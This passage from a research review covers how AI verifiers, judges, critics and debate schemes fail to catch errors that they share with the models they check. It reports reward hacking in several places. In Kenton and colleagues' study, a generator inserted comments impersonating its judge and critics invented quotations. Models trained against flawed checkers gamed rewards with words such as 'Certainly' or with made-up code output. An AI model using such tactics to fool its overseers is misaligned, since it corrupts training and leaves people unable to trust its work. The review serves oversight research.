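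These scores measure the quality of the final proofs, not how often the grader accepts wrong ones. The extra step also gives the generator new results to build on, so some of the gain may come from better solving. The step does not apply to a wrong proof that gets full marks three times at the start, because the pipeline accepts it immediately. MirageCheck, by contrast, re-examines only accepted answers. A developer worried about false acceptance could apply Dang and colleagues' step to accepted proofs too, but would have to measure how many correct proofs it rejects.

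The same model still grades the proofs of the separate claims, so it can accept a bad proof of a false claim and fail to find the counterexample. The evidence that removing the original proof helps is also thin. Of 73 extracted claims, Dang and colleagues' model settled 30 without seeing the earlier attempts and 25 when it could see them. They emphasise that the model failed on 20 of those 30 once it saw the earlier attempts. But the totals imply that it settled 15 other claims only when it could see them, so much of the difference may be chance.

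### Testing a solution on related problems

An unsolved problem has no answer key, but related problems may have one. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) judge a proposed solution by whether it helps a model solve those related problems. They put the solution into the prompt as a worked example and have the model attempt each related problem many times. The solution's score is the share of correct attempts, averaged over the related problems.

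One of their problems requires counting objects of a particular kind attached to a symmetry group. A wrong solution counted a different kind of object and reached 170, while the right answer is 11,504. A related problem is to count the same kind of object for another group, where the answer is already known. A model that follows the wrong solution will probably count the wrong objects there too and get a low score. The model doesn't have to spot the mistake for this check to work, because its answer is compared with the known one.

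The dataset, ExpertMath, has 70 research-level problems written by university mathematicians, along with 122 related ones. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed to solve 38 of the 70. For each of the 70, the researchers collected one expert solution and nine model solutions, four right and five wrong, and checked the models' reasoning by hand.

The table shows how often the top-scoring solution was right under the new scores and under ordinary judging, in which the same model reads a solution and rates it from 1 to 10. Choosing at random would succeed roughly half the time.

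| Model | Ordinary judging | Tested on related problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% |

All four models improved, by 2.5 to 14.5 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 9.1 points, or about six problems out of 70, and the chance that a right solution scored higher than a wrong one rose from 71.4% to 79.6%. Both methods used 64 attempts and a similar amount of computation, although eight attempts gave fairly stable scores.

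On problems that the model almost never solved, right solutions still scored higher than wrong ones on average under both methods. As problems got harder, this gap shrank sharply with ordinary judging but largely persisted with the new method. This is the best evidence so far that a check can remain useful on problems beyond the model's ability. The related problems must be of suitable difficulty, because the model fails those that are too hard whichever solution it sees and solves those that are too easy without help.

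Testing on related problems also misses some correct solutions. When Qwen3-235B judged model-written solutions in the ordinary way, it gave above-average scores to 90% of the correct ones and 53% of the wrong ones. Testing on related problems lowered these shares to 52% and at most 14%. A solution with a sound method and a slip in its last line might still score well, because the method carries over to the related problems.

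The scores rank solutions but do not show whether the best one is correct. Every problem in the experiment came with several correct solutions. For an unsolved problem, all the proposed solutions may be wrong, and one will still rank first.

The main obstacle is getting suitable related problems. The mathematicians received about $600 for each package of a main problem, its variants and solutions. Son and colleagues also tried making related problems automatically, from earlier papers or by asking Gemini 3 Pro for variants, and kept those for which three leading models gave the same answer. With GPT-OSS-20B, the top choice was then right 79% and 72% of the time, compared with 43% and 45% for ordinary judging. But models had supplied the labels for these tests, so a mistake shared by the three models could affect both the answer key and the results. On easier competition problems, ordinary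 judging did better, at 94% against 86%.

### A new conversation and a more specific question

An easier repair is to start a new conversation, so that the verifier does not see how the generator arrived at the work. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The table shows the share of planted errors that the reviews found, and the share of reported problems that were planted errors.

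| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| New conversation, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Same conversation, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

On a measure that combines the two columns, reviewing in a new conversation was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the old one. Its advantage over a single review in the old conversation could easily be due to chance. The first version of the paper reported that this advantage was significant, but Song withdrew that conclusion after finding that the records of one run could not be verified. The model also reviewed in Korean in the old conversation and in English in the new one, which further weakens the comparison.

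These results are less encouraging than Tsui's, in which models fixed many more errors when the text appeared to come from a user. The tasks differ, since Tsui's models continued a flawed solution and Song's reviewed finished work. A new conversation removes a possible source of bias but gives the verifier no new fact about the work. It also did not help Song's model find omissions. The model found 19% of them in a new conversation and 20% in a single review in the old one.

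Telling the verifier what to look for can help much more. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took models' explanations for moral judgments about pictured situations, removed a necessary step from some of them, and asked models to find the error.

| Prompt | Omissions found | Sound explanations wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General request to find errors | 31% | 20% | 55.5% |
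| List of error types, including omissions | 79% | 20% | 79.5% |
| Request aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 70.0% |

The list of error types more than doubled the share of omissions found without causing more false alarms. With the prompt aimed only at omissions, the model found a few more but flagged half the sound explanations. The 79% rate may not carry over to other models, since rates in the paper's main comparison of six models ranged from 30% to 68%.

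Repeating the check helped less than changing the question. In a separate test, Park and colleagues ran the check five times on each explanation. A single run found 28.4% of the omissions, and the five runs together found 42%. If every omission had the same chance of being found in each run, five runs would have found 81%.

Contradictions and invented details were much easier to find than omissions, whatever the prompt. A reader can see a contradiction in the text, but has to know what should be there to notice an omission. A checklist supplies some of that knowledge, though not the steps that the verifier does not know the argument needs.

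### Reference answers

A reference answer gives the verifier information it may be unable to work out for itself. *No Free Labels* found that an expert's answer greatly improved GPT-4o's judgments on questions it had failed. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had earlier reported that older models, when given a reference, could accurately judge answers to questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

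References can also narrow the gap between weak and strong judges. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), references written by GPT-4o made 11 open judges more accurate on average at comparing two responses, and brought small judges closer to the accuracy of much larger ones. A weaker judge can even overtake a stronger one, depending on the kind of help it gets. In Ma and colleagues' experiment on competition proofs, DeepSeek-R1 inflated scores less than the stronger, unaided o3 when given a marking scheme, but far more when given only a reference solution.

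The reference also has to contain the information the check needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge that looked for unsupported statements in summaries of articles. The judge scored 0.552 when it had a good summary of the article but not the article itself, no better than the 0.565 it scored with neither. It flagged accurate sentences as unsupported because the good summary did not mention the facts in them. With both the article and the good summary, it scored about 0.62.

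Judges do not always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with incorrect ones and making corresponding changes to the answers being graded. Many judges then graded unreliably because they relied on what they had learned in training instead of the reference. Common changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. A judge that disregards a false reference could also disregard a true one, so if it has learned the same falsehood as the generator, it may accept the generator's mistake even when given the right answer.

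### Running code

Running a program shows what it does without relying on a model's judgment. But a test also needs an expected result, which a person or model has to supply. Suppose a task asks how many days a trip from 3 May to 5 May lasts, counting both the first and last days. The answer is three, but a model that simply subtracts the dates will write a program that returns two. If it also writes a test that expects two, the program will pass despite the mistake.

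*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared tests written by a model with tests supplied by the benchmark. A compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model wrote 50 programs for each task, and the test results determined which one to submit. Separate hidden tests checked whether that program was right.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Chosen with the model's own tests | Chosen with supplied tests |
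|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

The model's own tests helped on every benchmark. They were almost as good as the supplied tests on MBPP+, but the gap was much wider on BigCodeBench. Part of that gap may arise because the researchers split one set of BigCodeBench tests into a visible part for choosing programs and a hidden part for scoring them, which made the visible tests unusually similar to the hidden ones.

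To find out why the model's own tests fell short, Galanti and colleagues had the model write 500 programs per task. In many cases, correct and incorrect programs passed and failed exactly the same tests, so the results couldn't distinguish them. Even a perfect method of choosing from those results would have fallen 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points short of the share of tasks with at least one correct program. The actual method lost another 4.3 to 7.7 points.

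This doesn't establish how often the tests shared the programs' mistakes. Two programs can also get identical results because the tests are too easy or miss the case where the programs differ. A researcher could measure shared mistakes by running the model's tests on both its program and a trusted solution. If the model's wrong program passes a test that the trusted solution fails, the test contains an error that favours the program. Comparing tests from several models would then show whether a model's own tests contain more of these errors than other models' tests do.

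### Numerical checks and formal proofs

Some mathematical problems ask for a number or an object that a computer can check. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, collected 113 such problems, most of them unsolved. For example, if a problem asks for an arrangement of points that beats the best known one, a program can confirm that the arrangement follows the rules and measure how good it is. Using these checks, the researchers found six new results, three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

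Other problems in the collection ask for an exact formula for a number known only approximately. The program accepts a formula that matches the number to 20 digits, or to all the known digits if there are fewer than 20. Wang and colleagues treat a match as strong evidence but not as proof. Two different numbers can agree to 20 digits. For example, *e* raised to the power π√163 has 18 digits before the decimal point and differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth, so the two are the same when rounded to 20 digits. A model also has to confirm that the formula follows the rules, such as the rule against including a copied decimal value, so part of the check still depends on a model's judgment.

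A formal proof checker settles whether a proof is valid, but only for the statement as written in the formal language, which may differ from the one the author intended.

This can happen when assumptions contradict each other. For example, a formal theorem might begin "let *n* be an even prime number greater than 2". No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and the checker will rightly accept the proof. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0.

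If a model misunderstands a problem, it can write the misunderstanding into the formal statement and then prove that statement correctly. Model-written tests have the same weakness. A second model can translate the formal statement back into ordinary language for comparison with the original problem, but it might misread the statement in the same way.

The part that needs human judgment is at least much smaller, because an expert has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 had 17 million lines that experts did not have to read.

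## Feeding verdicts back into revision and training

In most of the experiments above, a wrong verdict affected only the answer being graded. When a developer feeds verdicts back into revision, selection or training, a verifier's mistakes can also affect later work.

### Five rounds of feedback

Jin and colleagues tested revision with the six models from their medical audit. Each model answered a question about an image and then checked its answer in a new conversation. The generator then received the verifier's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to five rounds. The main test covered 6,000 starting answers, 200 for each combination of model and dataset.

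Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the models must also have replaced some right answers with wrong ones. The correction rates imply that this happened to between 3.5% and 6.1% of all answers. It may have happened partly because the models were instructed to give a corrected answer even when the verifier had accepted the old one. Running the loop with random verdicts would show how much of the loss of accuracy comes from repeated answering alone.

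With MirageCheck as the verifier, the share of initially wrong answers that passed at least one check while still wrong fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. The better verifier prevented the decline but did not improve accuracy overall, since rejecting a wrong answer does not give the generator the right one.

In a separate run on two of the datasets, accuracy fell for five of the six models, by up to 17.2 percentage points. Jin and colleagues call this a stress test and do not conclude that every feedback loop makes answers worse.

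### Searching for an answer that passes

A developer can also sample many separate attempts and submit one that the verifier accepts. Like revising a proof until the grader accepts it, this can produce a submission with an error that the verifier misses.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives a formula for the chance of submitting a right answer. Write *c* for the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, *s* for the chance that it is accepted at all, and *N* for the number of attempts. If the developer picks one of the accepted answers at random, then:

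chance of submitting a right answer = (*c* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

The last factor approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows, but *c* / *s*, the share of accepted answers that are right, does not change. Suppose a generator solves a problem 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
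|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 38% |
| 16 | 97% | 43% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 43% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated this limit with programs. Their verifier was a set of tests written by people, and a much larger set determined which programs were really correct. Programs that passed the verifier were wrong more often when weaker models wrote them, and for some models even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

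They also gave each correct program one point and subtracted points for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even with no points deducted for the attempts themselves. Easy tasks get a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

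*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that wrong programs from stronger models pass such tests more often, from 1.5% for the early model Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl's result because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its errors pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

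The same paper examined verdicts from eight model judges. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one changed the share of these problems solved by at most 0.3 percentage points. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, it raised the share solved by as much as 4.8 points.

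A generator and verifier can also share a mistake because both received the same false information. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inserted a misleading statement into programming tasks without changing what a correct program had to do. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and model-written tests selected one to submit.

The false statement worsened both the programs and the choice among them. In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the system more often submitted a wrong program when a correct one was available, by 0.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The model-written tests less often included inputs that contradicted the false statement. Removing the statement only from the verifier's instructions, with the programs unchanged, reduced these selection mistakes for all three verifiers tested. The researchers planted the shared error, so the experiment does not show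 how often models share such errors naturally.

### How verdicts train a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times and the verifier rewards the attempts it accepts. A common method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts one of four attempts, that attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. If it accepts all four or none, the comparison provides no training signal.

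*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in this kind of training. When errors are random, the strength of the learning signal depends on how much more often the verifier accepts right answers than wrong ones. For the plain check of medical images described earlier, that difference was about 10 percentage points, which would leave about a tenth of the signal.

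Training can still work despite many random errors. In one experiment in the review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Real verifiers' errors follow patterns that a model can learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), using a rule-based checker rather than a model verifier. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and programmed the checker to make particular mistakes. The table shows the share of new sums each model got right after training. Before training, the shares were 20.6% and 16.2%.

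| Checker's mistake | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
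| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay, although in one case OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when training ended. False rejections based on format did little harm because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

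When the checker accepted near misses, the models stopped improving early. After about 50 training steps, it accepted almost everything, so they had little reason to become more exact. Rewarding "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the models could add the word and still do the sum properly. Rewarding "python" taught them to write code and make up its output, since they could not run it.

The effect of rewarding a behavior depends on how common it is at the start of training and whether it tends to accompany right answers. Rewarding a common behavior causes collapse if it accompanies wrong answers, and usually stops progress early if it accompanies right ones. A rare behavior that accompanies wrong answers tends to disappear before it can do harm. One Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so mistakenly rewarding that word did not affect it.

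A verifier's average error rate cannot be used to predict how well the models trained with it will perform. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. The verifier then made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because it rewarded them for consistently guessing too high or too low.

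Using a perfect checker for one training step in ten largely prevented the early stop, but preventing the collapse required using it for half of the steps.

### Errors within a group of attempts

Comparing attempts within a group averages out a verifier's mistakes well only if the mistakes are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this for rule-based checkers that compare a final answer with a known one. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 24,998 mathematics problems eight times each. The checkers' errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so by the formula for the effective number of judges, eight attempts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

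Correlations were high for fractions, square roots and symbolic expressions, which the checkers can misread in the same way each time. They were close to zero for answers with units. Some of the overall correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others, an effect Xin did not separate out.

Xin did not train a model, and a high correlation does not necessarily make training worse. If a model gives eight right answers to a problem and the checker rejects them all, that group of answers provides no training signal. If the checker rejects only four, training pushes the model away from those four. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. But those errors were simulated and random. A checker that always rejects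 the same kind of answer would never reward the model for it.

### Model judges as the source of reward

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested real model judges in a project with 814 training runs. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned half a point.

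When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question alone. Judges accepted wrong answers from models they had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones.

Wrong rejections could spread much further. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. One judge, which the researchers had made strict so that the model would learn to admit uncertainty, rejected 11 of the 12 right answers. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, though none of those questions had been in the training set. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

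To confirm the cause, they copied another set of verdicts and changed only the 12 about former states. Llama refused 5% of the capitals when all 12 verdicts were acceptances and 90% when all 12 were rejections. A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem because the judges shared the doubt.

False rejections were much less harmful in the arithmetic experiment, where a model could give the same answer in another format. Here, a model could not get its right answer accepted by rewording it, and saying "I don't know" received a higher reward.

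Yue and Vance also rewarded each model for giving the answer that most of its own earlier attempts agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when those attempts disagreed. This worked almost as well as training with the answer key. The models learned when to trust their answers. However, the method cannot correct a mistake that a model makes consistently, because it rewards that mistake.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

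In weak-to-strong training, researchers train a stronger model on answers from a weaker one to see whether it can outperform the weaker one. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models this way on 15 language tasks. The weak models had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the strong ones 7 to 9 billion. The weak models had already trained on each task, so on average they were more accurate than the strong models at the start.

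| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model at the start | 75.1% |
| Weak model | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on the weak model's answers | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct answers | 86.3% |

The strong model gained more when its mistakes differed from the weak model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy. Much of the relationship therefore reflects how much more accurate the weak model was.

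One test of whether the strong model learned anything new from the weak one used questions that the weak model got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct answers. When trained instead on the weak model's answers, the strong model got 42.2% of these questions right. Some of its improvement therefore seems to come from what the weak model knew and the strong model didn't, not only from better use of what the strong model already knew.

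## AI systems as overseers of other AI systems

In scalable oversight, a weaker overseer, either a person or a model, supervises a more capable AI system. The overseer often cannot do the work itself, so most proposals give it help from other models. That help does little to catch mistakes that the helpers share with the system they are checking.

### Review by an earlier model

A developer can have an existing model judge its successor's work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind call this a natural way for AI development to proceed. They also expect that model judges could become a dominant source of training rewards for tasks without an answer key.

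An earlier model can oversee its successor only if it can recognise the successor's errors. But verifiers catch fewer errors from stronger generators, and two models from one developer usually learn from much of the same data, so they may make the same mistakes. The earlier model may also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, in which case its correct verdict is weak evidence that it will judge the next solution correctly.

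*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for testing whether an overseer finds the actual flaw in a solution. The datasets contain long solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and one mixed set covers law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked or described the errors. An overseer has to judge each solution and then say what is wrong with it.

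The table shows the best results from eight models released in 2024 and 2025. The F1 score combines the share of accepted solutions that are right with the share of right solutions that are accepted. The second column gives the score for accepting every solution, calculated from the size of each dataset.

| Material | F1, accepting everything | F1, best model | Flaws named by the best model | Flaws named by human experts |
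|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.44 | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.67 | 0.80 | 69% | not tested |
| University mathematics | 0.67 | 0.87 | 87% | not tested |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.51 | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | not applicable | not applicable | 40% | 26% |

The models did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The human experts often disagreed on these arguments too, so some of them may be ambiguous. In science, OpenAI's o3 located 79% of the flaws when it could compare the flawed solution with a correct one, so the unaided models missed some flaws because they didn't know the right answer.

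To test an oversight scheme, a researcher would pick a model that does poorly on one of these datasets as the judge, have a better model assist it, and count how many of the real flaws the judge then names. The medical set is the most useful for studying shared errors because models made all of its mistakes naturally, while people or models introduced many of the flaws in the other sets on purpose. A Claude model decided whether each named flaw matched the expert's description, and that step could introduce errors.

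### Panels and discussion

A panel of judges helps only if its members make mistakes on different answers. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small models. The best of ten possible three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

Developers sometimes have the models discuss an answer before voting. *Multi-LLM Debate* proves that similar models can converge on the majority opinion, and that if most of them learned the same misconception from their training data, they are likely to settle on it. Models can point out details that others overlooked, but *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) observes that copies of one model cannot supply a missing source or independent knowledge through discussion.

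Discussion can also lose right answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten copies of a small reasoning model answered 100 questions from each of two tests. After discussion, the share of questions that at least one copy got right fell from 75% to 73% on the first test and from 93% to 91% on the second. When the copies revised their answers separately, it stayed at 75% on the first and rose to 94% on the second. These differences are only two or three questions. On the second test, discussion still raised the group's accuracy to 90%, from 85% for a single copy. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that discussion can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) offers one explanation, which is that models rewarded for agreeing suppress their disagreements, the most useful information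 they have.

Mixing model families does not always help. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models changed their chosen option in only 4% to 5% of turns, whether they came from one family or several. But the 50 questions were matters of opinion, so the result doesn't show how often models keep a mistake. The paper suggests giving the debating models different information or tools instead, but leaves testing this to future work.

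### One critique before the verdict

A second model can act as a critic instead of a voter, looking for faults and leaving the verdict to the judge. This relies on the critic finding errors the judge would miss.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. A strong model generated an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged the answer. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge was given only the generator's argument for its answer.

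The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge did its own check, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (programming) | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
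| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B (programming) | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, false acceptance fell by 7 to 10 points and false rejection hardly changed. The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated their objections as claims to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings and both failures involved weaker models.

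The generation-verification gap did not predict which pairings would benefit, because all the strong models were better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose critiques were useless. The first critique produced the whole gain, and further rounds of argument did not help.

These results show that a critic can help even when it is a copy of the generator. But judges in the successful pairings ended up only about as accurate as the critic, and the critics' mistakes were mostly endorsements of wrong answers. If the copy endorses an error, the judge will probably accept it. Repeating the experiment with equally capable critics from other model families would show how many of those endorsements came from the critic sharing the generator's mistake.

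### Debate between copies of one model

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. The hope is that a false claim will have some flaw that the opponent can point out and the judge can understand.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate made a judge more accurate on questions about a text that only the debaters could read, partly because the debaters could quote it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

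Shared errors matter more in this second kind of task, such as mathematics or programming, because the opponent has to notice the flaw itself. In the first kind, a quotation gives the judge new information even if both debaters have the same misconceptions. As described earlier, coding agents from several developers computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. If the opponent is a copy of such an agent and reads the task the same way, it might check every line of the calculation without pointing out that it finds the wrong circle.

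Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, turns this into a theorem. Write *K* for the best score that the stronger debater could reach alone, and *η* for the value of the relevant knowledge that only its opponent has. Then:

advantage of debate = √(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*

If the debaters know the same things, *η* is 0 and debate adds nothing to self-critique. With *K* at 0.8, a small difference in knowledge (*η* = 0.1) adds 0.006, while a large one (*η* = 0.6) adds 0.2. Debaters who know different things may still fail to combine what they know. In one of Young's examples, the combined answer would score 1 and playing safe scores 0.7, so any bonus above 0.3 for arguing one's own side makes both debaters play safe.

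Supporters of debate dispute the theorem's assumption that a model working alone already makes full use of its knowledge. A model asked for a verdict may skim a plausible solution, whereas one rewarded for finding a fault has an incentive to test each step. The successful critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment are evidence for this, since each was the same model as the generator. Rewarding a model for finding faults can therefore produce an objection that it was able to find but would not otherwise have raised, but this cannot help if the model would not recognise the flaw even after a thorough search.

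Supporters of debate also argue that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support, since models argued best for positions they held. But when both copies of a model hold the same false belief, the copy defending that belief has the advantage.

### Human and model judges of debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each copy defended one of two statements, one of which was true. Judges chose between the statements before reading the debate and again afterward.

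Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise to 57.6% is less impressive because the judges started below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The 41.3% and 57.6% figures are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

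Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Combining human judges by weighted vote raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges significantly improved accuracy. When panels of similar models deliberated, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right one. In panels of different models, judges in a mistaken minority switched more often.

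Carro and colleagues always gave one debater the true statement to defend. In real use, the right answer has to be found first. If every copy of the model makes the same mistake, it might be that none of them proposes the right answer, and the debate will be between two wrong answers or between a wrong answer and a weak objection to it.

Human judges also share biases. In some debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used an argument designed to exploit such a bias, and judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases (62%).

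### Training with a critic

The experiments so far used debate only to judge finished answers. In the 2026 study from Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a single model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to act as both generator and critic on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each answer eight times without an answer key. The generator's reward was the share *r* of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*.

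Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the generator's answers contained such comments. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

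The generator and critic shared all their weights, which is further evidence that giving a critic an incentive to attack can help even when it has no different knowledge. But much of what the critic prevented was manipulation of the judge, which is easier to point out than a mistake both roles would make. Kenton and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining errors were such shared mistakes.

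The judge was also a limiting factor. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers trained it with an answer key, but it improved slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. Critics also learned to exploit the judge, and in early runs without a word limit they won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues regard this as the default outcome unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but left less room to explain a subtle error.

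Late in training, the critic rarely confirmed that an answer was right, even when instructed to do so for correct solutions. Its objections were therefore informative only to a judge that could check them. When the judge was weakened so that it could hardly solve the problems itself, the critic often made up quotations and easily swayed the judge. Letting the generator reply to the critique improved the weak judge's verdicts.

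### Larger gaps in capability

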